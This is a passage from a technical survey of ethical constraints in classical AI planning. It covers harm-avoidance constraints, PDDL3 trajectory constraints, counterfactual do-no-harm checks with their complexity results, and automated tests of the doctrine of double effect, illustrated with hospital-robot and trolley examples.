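Weld and Etzioni built the constraints into a partial-order planner. Instead of running forwards from the initial state, such a planner starts from the goal and adds actions that achieve whatever is still missing, fixing their order only where it has to. Before it adds an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint. A function called violation(*E*, *C*) returns the condition under which effect *E* would make *C* false. If the effect is ¬*P* and the constraint protects "*P* or *Q*", the function returns ¬*Q*, since losing *P* matters only when *Q* is false as well. If it returns "false", no conflict is possible and the planner can add the action. Otherwise, the planner has four options:

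1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in the initial state, the planner accepts the action.
2. **Confront.** If the effect is conditional, the planner adds a subgoal that its condition be false when the agent acts.
3. **Evade.** The planner adds steps so that the condition returned by the function is false after the action.
4. **Refuse.** The planner rejects the action and looks for another way to achieve the subgoal.

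In the disk example, the planner considers the command that deletes paper.tex, which has no backup. Its effect is that paper.tex is no longer a file on the disk, and the function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". Disavowing fails because the file exists at the start. Confronting fails because the command deletes the file unconditionally. The planner can evade the violation by copying the file to tape first, or it can refuse and free the space another way.

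Confronting would suit the hospital robot's enter-ward action because it strikes a person only if someone is behind the door. The planner would add the subgoal that nobody is behind the door, and might achieve it by having the robot ask the person to step aside.

As Weld and Etzioni word it, the disavow rule can allow a plan that violates the constraint. Suppose the softbot copies paper.tex to tape, deletes it from the disk and then erases the tape to reuse it. Erasing the tape makes it true that paper.tex is not on tape. The rule allows this because it was also true at the start. But the file is now gone from both places, which violates the constraint under the formal definition. The rule is sound when the constraint protects a single fact. When the constraint can be satisfied in more than one way, the planner should disavow an effect only if the whole constraint was already false for that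 object at the start.

Checking one action against one constraint takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts the action changes and *c* is the size of the constraint in a standard logical form. Refusing takes constant time, disavowing takes time proportional to the size of the initial state, and confronting takes time proportional to the size of the effect's condition. Evading takes as long as working out what must be true before the action.

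Forbidding actions or states changes the number of plans the search has to consider in ways that are hard to predict. Each prohibition leaves fewer options to explore, which may speed up the search. But any safe plan that remains may be much longer, and if there is none, the planner may never stop.

### Cleaning up afterwards

To handle restore constraints, the planner first finds a safe plan for the goal, ignoring these constraints. It then lists every protected fact that the plan has changed for the worse and tries to add actions that restore each one. If it runs out of ways to restore a fact, it abandons that fact and moves on to the next. Clean-up actions can undo other protected facts (wiping a counter may put crumbs on the floor), so the planner has to check them too.

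This procedure can fail to find a tidy plan even when one exists. Suppose the hospital robot can enter the ward through a fire door that only a porter can close, or through a side door that closes by itself. Each route takes one action, so the planner may choose the fire door in the first phase. It then can't close that door in the second phase and fails, although the side door would have left nothing to clean up. Letting the planner revise its first phase would solve this, but it might then have to search through every way of achieving the goal.

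Weld and Etzioni report that the problem did not arise in the cases they looked at, though they give no experimental figures. They say this is because most actions on a computer or in a kitchen are easy to reverse, and the agent can usually clean up one mess without disturbing another. Under those conditions, the extra work grows only in proportion to the number of clean-up goals. Actions in a hospital are harder to reverse, since no later action can restore a used dose of medicine or a lost hour of sleep.

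### What Weld and Etzioni left open

The 1994 paper calls itself a "call to arms" and says that its constraints may not be the right way to formalise harm. Its planner makes the usual assumptions of classical planning, including complete knowledge of the initial state. It also does not support axioms, so the modeller has to list every indirect effect by hand.

Some tasks require damage. An agent must break eggs to make an omelette, but neither constraint limits how many it breaks. Weld and Etzioni suggest marking valuable resources so that the agent uses as little of them as possible. They warn that finding the plan that uses the least may require examining every plan that reaches the goal.

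Weld and Etzioni had more trouble with the second half of Asimov's law, about harm through inaction. They call an agent vigilant if it prevents a human from harming herself, and find a primitive form of this in programs that ask whether the user really wants to delete all her files. They also consider naming the person whose actions a constraint covers. A constraint naming "Sam" would make the agent tidy up after Sam and try to stop him from doing anything unsafe, and one naming "everyone" would make it do the same for all other agents.

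They see several problems with this. The agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to achieve, so it may undo something he wants. It can't tell when he has finished, so it may clear away his tools while he is still using them. If it lacks full information, it may turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent. They also expect people to find a vigilant agent extremely annoying. A hospital robot that blocked a patient from getting out of bed would also raise the question of whether she has the right to take the risk, which the paper doesn't address.

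### Constraints on the whole course of a plan

Dont-disturb covers every moment of a plan and restore covers only the end. Many rules fall in between, such as "check the doorway before opening the door". PDDL3, the version of the planning language introduced for the 2006 International Planning Competition, provides constraints on the whole sequence of states, from the initial one to the last. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines five of these constraints.

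| Constraint | Meaning | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state | always pump-on |
| sometime φ | φ is true in at least one state | sometime robot-disinfected |
| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch | at-most-once pump-off |
| sometime-before φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ was true in an earlier state | sometime-before door-open doorway-checked |
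| sometime-after φ ψ | Whenever φ is true, ψ is true then or later | sometime-after pump-off nurse-informed |

These constraints are easy to misread. At-most-once allows a single outage of any length. Sometime-before is satisfied if the robot checked the doorway once in the morning, even if it opens the door repeatedly all day. The language also has a timed constraint, always-within, which *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) covers. It sets a deadline, such as requiring the pump to be on again within two minutes whenever it is off.

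"Always" also differs from dont-disturb when the condition is false in the initial state. If the pump is already off, "always pump-on" is violated from the start and the task has no solution, even though the robot didn't turn the pump off. Dont-disturb(pump-on) would impose no constraint in that case. A modeller can express dont-disturb in PDDL3 by checking the initial state and writing an "always" constraint only for the instances that are true there.

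Most planners don't accept such constraints directly, so researchers usually compile them away, which means rewriting the task as an ordinary one with the same solutions. For "always φ", a compiler can give each action an extra precondition that guarantees φ afterwards. It finds this precondition by regression. In the formula φ, it replaces each fact *f* with

"the action makes *f* true, or *f* is true already and the action does not make it false".

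After enter-ward, person-struck is true if someone was behind the door or if it was already true. To enforce the rule that nobody may ever be struck, the compiler therefore gives enter-ward the precondition that nobody is behind the door and nobody has yet been struck. Weld and Etzioni's planner would reach the same condition about the door by confronting the effect during the search.

Mantenoglou and colleagues compared compilers on 280 tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes each. The planner solved 245 tasks with the established compiler, TCORE, which writes out a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. Their two new compilers avoid these copies, and the planner solved 246 tasks with one and 238 with the other. The tasks these compilers produced had about eight actions on average, compared with 21,000 for TCORE, so a person can read and correct them much more easily. TCORE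 still did best on an older set of tasks with hundreds of constraints. A designer with a long list of prohibitions may therefore have to choose between a model that people can inspect and one that the planner can solve quickly.

Compilation guarantees that every plan the planner returns obeys the constraints, but a language model that writes plans directly offers no such guarantee. *LexiCon* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) translated constrained planning tasks into English and asked language models for the shortest valid plan. In the block-stacking tasks, OpenAI's o3 found it 76% of the time with one constraint, 30% with three and never with ten. The benchmark's generator chooses constraints that make the shortest plan longer, so the decline reflects longer plans as well as more constraints. Newer models have since replaced those tested, and these figures don't measure what the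 newer ones can do. The benchmark checks each answer with a separate program, a sensible precaution for any planner that can break a constraint.

### Recognising that a violation lies ahead

Many moral rules can be expressed as a list of conditions that must never be true. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies this special case. An avoid condition φ is a formula that must be false in every state of the plan, including the first. The obvious method is to search forwards and discard any state in which φ is true. This is correct but can waste a lot of time, because the search may explore thousands of states from which every route to the goal passes through a state where φ is true.

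Suppose φ is pump-off, and the robot has driven to an annex where the only socket powers a patient's pump. If its battery is empty, it can't deliver the medicine without unplugging the pump. The pump is still on, so simple pruning keeps the state, and the planner examines every variation of it, with the lights on or off and the lift on any floor. The robot can still avoid causing harm by staying where it is, but it has no permissible way to reach its goal.

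Steinmetz and colleagues detect such states with what they call φ-traps. A φ-trap is a set of states such that φ is true in every goal state in the set, and that every action leading out of the set starts or ends in a state where φ is true. No plan starting inside the set can therefore reach the goal without making φ true, so the planner can discard the whole set.

The planner learns these sets from its own failures. When it has exhausted a group of states without finding a way to the goal, it looks for a short description that covers them and still meets both conditions. For the robot in the annex, the steps might be as follows:

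1. The planner picks a fact that conflicts with the goal, here "medicine not delivered". This covers too much, because a robot in the ward could simply unload.
2. It adds "robot in annex", which rules out unloading. But a robot with a charged battery could still drive away.
3. It adds "battery empty". The robot can now only unplug the pump, which makes φ true, so the description is a φ-trap.

The learned description doesn't mention the lights or the lift, so it rules out all those variations at once. A second method starts with every combination of, say, two facts and removes those that fail the conditions. A third groups similar states into blocks and discards a block if every path from it to the goal crosses a block in which φ is always true.

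Each task in the 2022 experiments was limited to 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory. The best method overall combined learning with an initial set of two-fact traps.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved by simple pruning | Solved with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find any plan | 573 | 271 | 279 |
| Find a cheapest plan | 573 | 192 | 198 |
| Prove that no plan exists | 290 | 83 | 139 |

Traps made little difference when a permissible plan existed. In three of the domains, φ ruled out only states in which φ was already true, so there was nothing to predict. Traps helped much more in proving that no permissible plan exists. In many of these tasks, the researchers had added bans on combinations of roads until no route was left, which suits a method that reasons about φ.

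Adding the ban to every action's preconditions did far worse than either method, solving 43 of the 573 tasks when any plan was acceptable. Much of the problem came from how the standard translation software expanded the formulas. The 2025 compilers produce much smaller tasks, but their tests did not include traps, so it is unclear which approach would do better now.

### When every plan breaks a rule

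The more rules a designer adds, the more likely it is that no plan obeys them all. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, analyse this in a mathematical model of moral reasoning with limited computing resources. They treat rules as hard barriers, giving a sequence of actions its ordinary value if it obeys every rule and minus infinity otherwise. Rules therefore prune the search, because the agent can save effort by ignoring sequences that break them. However, the set of admissible sequences shrinks as the agent takes more people into account or looks further ahead, and it may become empty. For example, a rule against annoying anyone is easy to keep in an empty corridor but may be impossible to keep in a full waiting room.

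Their account is theoretical, and they call its portraits of ethical theories caricatures. The planning results only partly support it. Fewer admissible plans don't always mean less work, because the remaining plans may be longer. In one LexiCon task, a ban on unlocking a door, together with two other constraints, lengthened the shortest plan from 4 actions to 14.

Whether the admissible set can be empty also depends on the kind of rule. Under dont-disturb constraints alone, doing nothing is always admissible. The set can be empty when the agent must also reach a goal or carry out a duty, when an "always" constraint is false from the start, or when exogenous events violate a constraint. In the switch case, no plan satisfies "all six people are alive in every state", because the trolley kills someone whatever the bystander does.

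Minus infinity can't be used to rank the plans in such a case, because a plan that breaks one small rule has the same value as a plan that breaks ten serious ones. The designer has to decide separately what the agent should do.

The agent can refuse, as Weld and Etzioni recommend when an order conflicts with a dont-disturb constraint. Refusal suits a softbot, whose work on files can wait, but it suits a hospital robot less well if a patient is waiting for blood. Refusal also requires knowing that no permissible plan exists, and a planner that runs out of time has not shown this. The best method in the 2022 experiments failed to prove unsolvability for 151 of the 290 unsolvable tasks. A robot that stops should therefore tell a person whether it proved that no permissible plan exists or ran out of time.

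The designer can instead rank the rules by seriousness. Lindner and colleagues describe a 2016 proposal by Louise Dennis and others that compares plans by their worst violations. Under this proposal, a plan that annoys someone is better than one that injures someone. If the comparison stops at the worst violation, a plan that injures one person ties with one that injures five. Grandi and colleagues' ranking method avoids this tie when it counts violations within each rank.

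A third approach is to minimise violations. The modeller treats each rule as a soft constraint, adding a fact that becomes permanently true when the plan breaks the rule and attaching a penalty to that fact. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest total penalty. This is harder than finding any acceptable plan, because in the worst case the agent has to examine every plan to know which is best. Weld and Etzioni avoided numerical utilities partly for this reason.

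The three approaches can lead to different choices. Suppose the robot can deliver urgent blood either by unplugging the oxygen pump to charge itself, or by sounding its horn, leaving a fire door open, and blocking a corridor. A robot that refuses any plan that breaks a rule stays put. A robot that ranks the rules takes the second plan, because its worst violation is less serious. A robot that minimises the number of violations unplugs the pump, because that breaks only one rule. A high enough penalty for unplugging the pump would prevent this.

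A planner may break a softened rule even when the rules don't conflict. If breaking the rule carries a penalty of 5 and the detour that respects it adds 6 in action costs, a planner that minimizes the total will break the rule. It is safer to plan with every rule as a hard constraint first, and to soften the less important ones only after the planner has proved that no permissible plan exists. Rules against the most serious harms can stay hard throughout, so that if the softened task has no solution either, the robot stops and calls for help.

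## Checking whether a plan causes or allows harm

A ban on a state applies regardless of what causes it. For example, if a power cut will stop a pump at noon, a hospital robot has no acceptable plan under the rule "always pump-on", even though the robot has nothing to do with the power supply. To hold the robot responsible only for harm that it causes or could prevent, a checker has to compare what happens under the plan with what would have happened otherwise. Bourgne, Inoue and colleagues (2022) argue that questions of causation are unavoidable once planning systems refer to ethical norms.

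A plan has to be checked as a whole, because checking each action separately can forbid acceptable plans and miss harmful ones. It would forbid the robot to take off an old dressing, which exposes the wound, even if the next step is to put on a clean one. It can also miss the harm in a plan that parks a bed across a ward's rear exit and leaves a linen cart at the front exit, because each action blocks only one exit but together they trap the patients.

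Lindner and colleagues therefore judge a complete plan by the state it ends in, after every scheduled event has occurred.

### Three definitions

Let π be a plan and *sₙ* its final state. Under the utilitarian principle, π is permissible exactly when

*u*(*sₙ*) ≥ *u*(*s′*) for every reachable state *s′*.

"Reachable" must mean reachable as a final state. In both trolley cases everyone is alive at the start, so the initial state has a total of 6, but no plan ends with a total above 4. If the initial state counted, no plan would be permissible, yet Lindner and colleagues accept both pulling the lever and pushing the man.

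Under the do-no-harm principle, a plan π is permissible exactly when every fact with a negative value that is true in the final state *sₙ* would still be true at the end whichever subset of π's actions the agent had replaced with the empty action. The size of the negative value makes no difference, and neither does any good the plan does. For example, an injection that saves a patient's life is impermissible if it causes a bruise with a value of −0.1.

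The Asimovian principle compares π with everything the agent could have done, not just with parts of π. The plan is permissible exactly when, for each bad fact in *sₙ*, no alternative plan ends with that fact false. These alternatives don't have to reach the agent's goal. If they did, pulling the lever would be permissible, because the only way to save the five is to let the one man die. Lindner and colleagues reject pulling the lever because the man would have lived if the bystander had done nothing.

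Any plan that satisfies the Asimovian principle also satisfies do-no-harm, since leaving out part of a plan is one of the agent's alternatives.

### What happens when an action is left out

Leaving out one action can make a later one impossible. Suppose the hospital robot's plan is enter-ward followed by unload, and an open fire door has a negative value. If the checker replaces enter-ward with the empty action, the robot stays in the corridor, but unload requires it to be in the ward. Under the usual rules the sequence is no longer a plan, so the checker could not use it to determine whether the robot caused the door to be open.

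Lindner and colleagues use modified rules for these comparisons. Let Δ(*s*, *a*) be the state that results from action *a* and any event due at that step. Then

*sᵢ₊₁* = Δ(*sᵢ*, *aᵢ*) if the preconditions of *aᵢ* are true in *sᵢ*, and *sᵢ₊₁* = *sᵢ* otherwise.

When the checker skips unload, the robot ends up in the corridor with the medicine, and the door is still closed. The original plan therefore caused the door to be open, so do-no-harm forbids the plan. Adding close-fire-door at the end would make it permissible.

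Taken literally, the second half of this formula skips both the impossible action and any event due at that step, so a trolley would stand still whenever the checker skipped an action. A program based on the definition should replace the impossible action with the empty one and let the event happen.

Timing also explains why the checker replaces actions instead of deleting them. In a 2018 workshop version, Lindner and colleagues worded the test as deleting a subset of the actions. Suppose the bystander waits for one step and then pulls the lever, too late to save the five. Deleting the wait would move the pull to time 0, where it saves them, so the plan would count as causing their deaths. Replacing actions never moves the pull from time 1, so the five die in every comparison and the plan passes.

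### The trolley verdicts

Doing nothing misses the goal in both trolley cases, so it isn't strictly a plan, but Lindner and colleagues judge it all the same.

| Case and behaviour | Final total | Bad fact at the end | Utilitarian | Do-no-harm | Asimovian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch: pull | 4 | The one man is dead | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Switch: do nothing | −4 | The five are dead | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
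| Footbridge: push | 4 | The man is dead on the track | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Footbridge: do nothing | −4 | The five are dead | Impermissible | Permissible | Impermissible |

Do-no-harm forbids pulling and pushing because the man survives if the checker leaves the action out of the plan. It always permits doing nothing because there is no action to leave out.

The Asimovian principle permits no plan because it tests each death separately and doesn't account for the fact that no plan saves all six.

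None of the three principles distinguishes the switch case from the footbridge case. Distinguishing them requires testing whether the man's death was a means of saving the five.

### Why do-no-harm has to test every subset

Suppose a robot plans to unplug a patient's running oxygen pump to free the socket, and then cut the power to the room so that an electrician can work. Either action alone would stop the pump.

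| Actions the checker keeps | Pump at the end |
|---|---|
| unplug, cut-power | Off |
| unplug | Off |
| cut-power | Off |
| Neither | On |

If a checker left out only one action at a time, the pump would be off in every comparison, and neither action would appear to make a difference. The definition by Lindner and colleagues also covers leaving out both, which keeps the pump running, so the plan is impermissible. This is the intended verdict, because the plan did stop the pump. The test applies to the plan as a whole, so nobody has to decide which of the two actions was to blame.

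Comparing the plan only with doing nothing would also detect the harm in this case, but it would miss others. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that removes a harm and then brings it back. Suppose someone else has already unplugged the pump, and the robot reconnects it before carrying out the same two actions. The pump now ends up off whether the robot follows the plan or does nothing. Of the eight ways to keep or leave out these three actions, only reconnecting the pump and doing nothing else leaves it running, so a checker must try that combination to detect the harm.

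The test still misses harm that an outside event would have caused anyway. If the robot unplugs the pump at time 0 and the building loses power at time 3, the pump is off at the end no matter what the checker leaves out, so the plan passes. Most people would say the robot harmed the patient, who went without oxygen for longer. The modeller can catch this by adding a bad fact that becomes true only if the pump is off before the power cut.

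### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues proved that checking a plan against the utilitarian or Asimovian principle is PSPACE-complete, while checking it against the do-no-harm principle is co-NP-complete. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, though it may need exponential time. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a program can check quickly.

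The utilitarian proof shows that a fast checker could be used to decide quickly whether any planning task has a solution. The construction adds two facts, *g₁* and *g₂*, to an arbitrary planning task, both false at the start. One new action makes *g₁* true and has no preconditions. Another makes *g₂* true but can be taken only when the task's original goal holds. Each new fact is worth 1 when true, everything else is worth 0, and *g₁* becomes the new goal. The one-action plan that makes *g₁* true has a total value of 1. It is permissible unless the agent can reach a total of 2, which is possible exactly when the original task has a solution.

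The Asimovian proof uses a plan with no actions. The planning task has a single goal fact that is initially false, and the fact's being false has value −1. Doing nothing is then permissible exactly when no plan achieves the goal. (One sentence in the paper reverses this condition, but the theorem still holds because deciding that no plan exists is also PSPACE-complete.) For example, if the goal is for a patient to stop bleeding, the robot can justify doing nothing only by showing that none of its possible plans would stop the bleeding.

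Checking do-no-harm is easier in one respect. To show that a plan is impermissible, it is enough to name one bad fact and one set of actions to leave out, and a program can quickly run the shortened plan to confirm that the fact is false at the end. The hard part is finding that set. The proof uses 3SAT, a standard problem that asks whether some choice of true and false values for a list of variables satisfies every clause in a formula. It turns the formula into a plan whose actions come in this order:

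1. For each variable, an action makes it true. All variables start false, so leaving the action out keeps that variable false.
2. For each clause, an action records that the clause is satisfied, if it is.
3. One action achieves the goal and, if every clause is satisfied, makes a fact *b* true.
4. A last action makes *b* false, which is the only bad outcome.

The full plan ends with *b* false. To avoid this, the checker has to leave out the last action and keep a combination of variable actions that satisfies the formula. For example, if the formula is true only when the first variable is true and the second is false, the checker has to keep the first variable's action and leave out the second's. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and no known method always avoids an exponential search.

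The third action makes *b* false in both the 2018 and 2019 versions, which must be a mistake, because *b* could then never become true and no shortened plan would avoid the harm. The proof works if the action makes *b* true instead.

Short plans are therefore easy to check for do-no-harm. A plan of ten actions has 1,024 variants, counting the plan itself, a plan of 20 has about a million, and a plan of 40 has more than a trillion. A plan that ends with no bad facts passes at once, however long it is.

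The other two principles are hard to check even for short plans, and the hardness proofs use a plan with one action and an empty plan. The check is hard because it must consider alternative plans, which can be long. A modeller can make it easier by limiting the length of the alternatives. If the limit grows only in proportion to the size of the task, a better plan is short enough to serve as evidence that the original plan violates the principle, and both checks drop to co-NP. A limit is also morally reasonable, since a robot can hardly be blamed for overlooking a rescue that takes a billion steps.

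### Harm at the start and harm repaired later

Weld and Etzioni's constraints protect facts that are true when the agent receives its orders, while do-no-harm depends on the outcomes that parts of the plan would have led to. Their results differ for several plans involving the oxygen pump, where the protected fact is that the pump is on.

| Plan | Dont-disturb | Restore | Do-no-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
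| The pump is off at the start, and the robot leaves it alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The pump is off at the start, and the robot reconnects it, then unplugs it again | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| The pump is on, and the robot unplugs it, then plugs it back in | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The pump is on, and the goal requires it to be off | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |

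Do-no-harm gives the better verdict on the robot that reconnects the pump and then unplugs it, but the same reasoning discourages temporary help. A robot that never offers a cold patient a blanket passes the test, while one that lends a blanket and collects it at the end of its round fails, because the patient would have stayed warm if the robot had left out the last step.

Dont-disturb is safer for the robot that unplugs the pump and plugs it back in, but do-no-harm would also forbid this plan if the model included a permanent fact recording the outage. The difference in computation is harder to remove, because dont-disturb requires the planner to look up whether something was true at the start, while do-no-harm may require running the plan again for every subset of its actions.

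### Searching for plans that do no harm

All these tests apply to a plan that already exists. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a master's project at the University of Freiburg, builds the do-no-harm test into the search itself. Benninger modified Fast Downward, a widely used classical planner, and based his method on A*, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. He added a penalty to this estimate for each bad fact that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of its actions. A partial plan with such a fact gets lower priority but isn't discarded, because a later action might repair the harm.

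Benninger compared five ways of doing this:

- The full method tests every subset of every partial plan.
- The early-stopping method does the same but stops at the first avoidable harm.
- The recursive method saves the outcomes for all subsets of a partial plan and extends them when it adds an action.
- The approximate method adds a penalty for every bad fact, whoever caused it, and runs the exact test only on plans that reach the goal.
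- The final-check method searches as usual and tests only plans that reach the goal.

He tried them on four problems based on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In his version, the player can run over a cat, and a train crashes if a crate is on the track when it passes. Each run had a one-hour limit. The times below, in seconds, are from 2018 and come from runs that used a standard estimate of the remaining distance to the goal.

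| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest plan, ignoring harm | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the permissible plan | 10 | 9 | 22 | 22 |
| Ordinary A*, ignoring harm | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Full | 0.429 | 0.767 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Early-stopping | 0.015 | 0.679 | 0.254 | over 3,600 |
| Recursive | 5.217 | 0.312 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
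| Approximate | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 775 |
| Final-check | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 809 |

Problems 3 and 4 have permissible plans of the same length, but the final-check method took 809 seconds on Problem 4, over a thousand times as long as on Problem 3. The problems differ only in that a train crash nobody can prevent happens at the first step of Problem 4. The checker can pass a plan if nothing bad has happened, but the crash is a bad fact in almost every state, so the checker has to show that the player didn't cause it. For a 22-step plan, this means going through all 4,194,304 subsets of the steps. If most of the 809 seconds went to that check, a plan with ten more steps would take more than nine days.

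Rejecting harmful plans was much quicker. On Problem 4, the final-check method went through more than 5,000 plans that reached the goal before it found a permissible one. The check compares each plan with the empty plan first. The cat survives if the player does nothing, so that one comparison is enough to reject any plan that kills the cat. This explains why testing only finished plans worked so well here, though four small puzzles can't show that it would work as well elsewhere.

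The estimate of the remaining distance often did little to speed up the search because it ignores harm. It treats running over the cat as a good shortcut, so the planner kept generating slightly different plans that did so. Benninger suggested developing an estimate that accounts for harm. He also suggested forbidding even temporary harm, so that the planner could permanently discard a harmful state without checking whether a later action repairs the harm.

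His work also showed that the verdict can depend on how the modeller writes an action. Fast Downward turns "move right" into a separate action for each square. In one example, the player moves right twice and pushes a crate up to its goal, while another crate stays on the track and the train hits it. If the checker leaves out the first move, the second becomes impossible because it starts from a square the player hasn't reached, so this model permits the plan. With a general "move right" action, the player would instead have stopped one square short and pushed the other crate off the track, so that model forbids the plan. Rewriting the actions in this general form increased the translation time from 0.07 to 32.9 seconds.

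The first verdict, which Benninger treats as a mistake, is arguably the better one, because the crash would also have happened if the player had done nothing. Under the second model, the plan violates do-no-harm because leaving out one move would have prevented the crash by luck. So with general actions, an agent can violate do-no-harm by merely allowing harm.

### Later planners

*Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* avoids the subset test by using a simpler definition of causing. A plan causes a bad fact if the fact is true at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. The method adds a marker for each bad fact. Any action that makes the fact true also sets the marker, and any action that makes the fact false clears the marker. The goal also requires that, for each bad fact, either the fact or its marker is false at the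 end. An ordinary planner can solve the resulting task, which has only one extra fact for each bad fact.

The markers catch the robot that unplugs the pump and cuts the power, and the robot that reconnects the pump only to unplug it again. But if the pump is already off and stays off, a plan that cuts the power still counts as causing the outage, because cut-power has "pump off" among its effects. The subset test would let this plan pass. Richens, Beard and Thompson raise a more general objection in *Counterfactual harm*, showing that no definition based only on what actually happened can identify harmful actions in every scenario.

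Exogenous events are a greater problem for markers. The 2022 planner has no such events, and in its version of the switch case, pulling the lever directly makes it true that the one man will die. In the 2019 encoding, pulling the lever changes only the lever, and a later event kills the man. If markers were attached only to the agent's actions, the bystander would not count as causing his death. Markers therefore suit domains where only the agent acts. The counterfactual test is still needed when exogenous events, such as a trolley's movement or a power cut, also change the world.

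The 2022 planner also searches for utilitarian plans. It takes the combination of facts with the highest total value and uses an ordinary planner to look for a plan that reaches it. If there is none, it tries the next best combination. If the best combination it can reach doesn't include the original goal, it reports that no permissible plan exists. With 30 true-or-false facts there are over a billion combinations, so the search can take far too long.

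More recent work has focused more on writing the rules than on testing for causation. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to draft rules for a given task from principles such as privacy. A person edits the rules and rates their importance from 1 to 5, and the program turns the rules into action costs for Fast Downward. The planner weighs the rules against other costs, but it doesn't test whether the finished plan caused a harm. In an earlier evaluation with an open-weight model, the method successfully generated code 82.2% of the time, which Zhong and colleagues call promising but not exceptional.

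### Does complexity rule out a perfect moral planner?

Stenseke uses results like these to support the much broader claim that "perfect moral machines are impossible". He illustrates the problem with a salad bar. If ingredients can taste good separately but bad together, the only sure way to find the best salad is to consider every combination. With 30 ingredients and one combination per second, this would take about 34 years. He finds similar difficulties in most of the moral problems he analyses, including some that no algorithm can solve.

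The comparison fits do-no-harm well, since actions can also be harmless separately and harmful together. But the complexity results describe the worst case. If P and NP differ, as most computer scientists assume, no method is fast on every plan. A hospital robot's plans may be easier to check, since many of its tasks may take fewer than 20 steps, and often only a few of those steps can affect a given harm.

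Some of Stenseke's reasons don't apply to classical planning. A classical task has a finite number of states and a known starting point, so every check described here would eventually give the right answer. The utilitarian check is PSPACE-complete, but so is deciding whether a plan exists, and people still use planners.

His argument does apply to a robot that has to decide quickly and must never be wrong. On Problem 4, Benninger's program took 13 minutes to approve a 22-step plan, and a patient might not be able to wait that long. The robot could use a quicker test, such as dont-disturb. But dont-disturb rejects some plans that do-no-harm allows, such as unplugging the pump briefly, and allows some that do-no-harm forbids, such as reconnecting the pump and then unplugging it again. The robot could also do nothing, which always satisfies do-no-harm, even when the patient suffers as a result.

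## Telling harm used as a means from harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect distinguishes pulling the lever from pushing the man. To make the same distinction, a program has to work out whether the death helped the plan succeed and what the agent was trying to achieve.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence as long as they do not intend the attacker's death. A common modern example compares two bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other bombs a military target knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Many people condemn only the first pilot, whose plan depends on the civilians' deaths. Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine never allow killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions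 may allow it, but they require a stronger justification than for causing the same death as a side effect.

### Conditions for a theorem prover

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a form that a program can check. An action complies if it meets five conditions:

1. No rule forbids the action.
2. Its net utility is greater than some positive amount γ.
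3. The agent intends the good effects and none of the bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not be in a situation that calls for the action.

They formalised everything except the agent's reluctance, which requires reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, repeated the list and again left that condition to future work. Traditional statements of the doctrine also require the agent to avoid the bad effect if it can achieve the good one without it, but the formal version does not. It would let a hospital robot wake a whole ward on its way to a delivery, even if a route down an empty corridor were equally quick, provided the delivery did enough good.

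Govindarajulu and Bringsjord need to know a system's intentions and prohibitions to check it against the doctrine of double effect. They imagine two self-driving cars with the same utility function that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can, so only its action violates the doctrine. Nobody can verify a black box that only turns sensor readings into actions. An inspector could ask it to report its intentions, but would have to trust its answer.

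The formal conditions also favour permission when information is missing. An action counts as not forbidden if the prover cannot derive a prohibition, so a rule or a bad intention that nobody recorded has no effect.

In their simulations, a trolley on track 1 is heading for two people at positions 4 and 5. The agent can divert the trolley to track 2, where a third person stands at position 3, or push that person onto track 1 in front of the trolley. Each death has a utility of −1, and γ is 0.5. The program starts with an obligation to save the two people and derives the agent's intention from it.

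| | Diverting the trolley | Pushing the person |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the model | 39 | 38 |
| Time to simulate doing nothing | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Time to simulate the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check whether the death is a means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Verdict | Complies | Violates the condition on means |

Checking prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together. These times are from 2017. In 2021, the same prover took less than a second to prove that a gun had to lock itself against a mass shooter, and three seconds to prove that someone was allowed to shoot an attacker to save four police officers. All of these models are small and written by hand, so the times are weak evidence of how long a working robot would take.

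To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord remove every statement that mentions a person or thing involved in the bad effect. If the good effect then fails to occur, the bad effect was a means to it. (The printed formula keeps the statements it should remove, but the text around it is clear.) Diverting the trolley still saves the two people when the third is removed from track 2, so the third person's death is a side effect. In the pushing case, the trolley kills the two when the person to be pushed is removed, so that person's death is a means of saving them.

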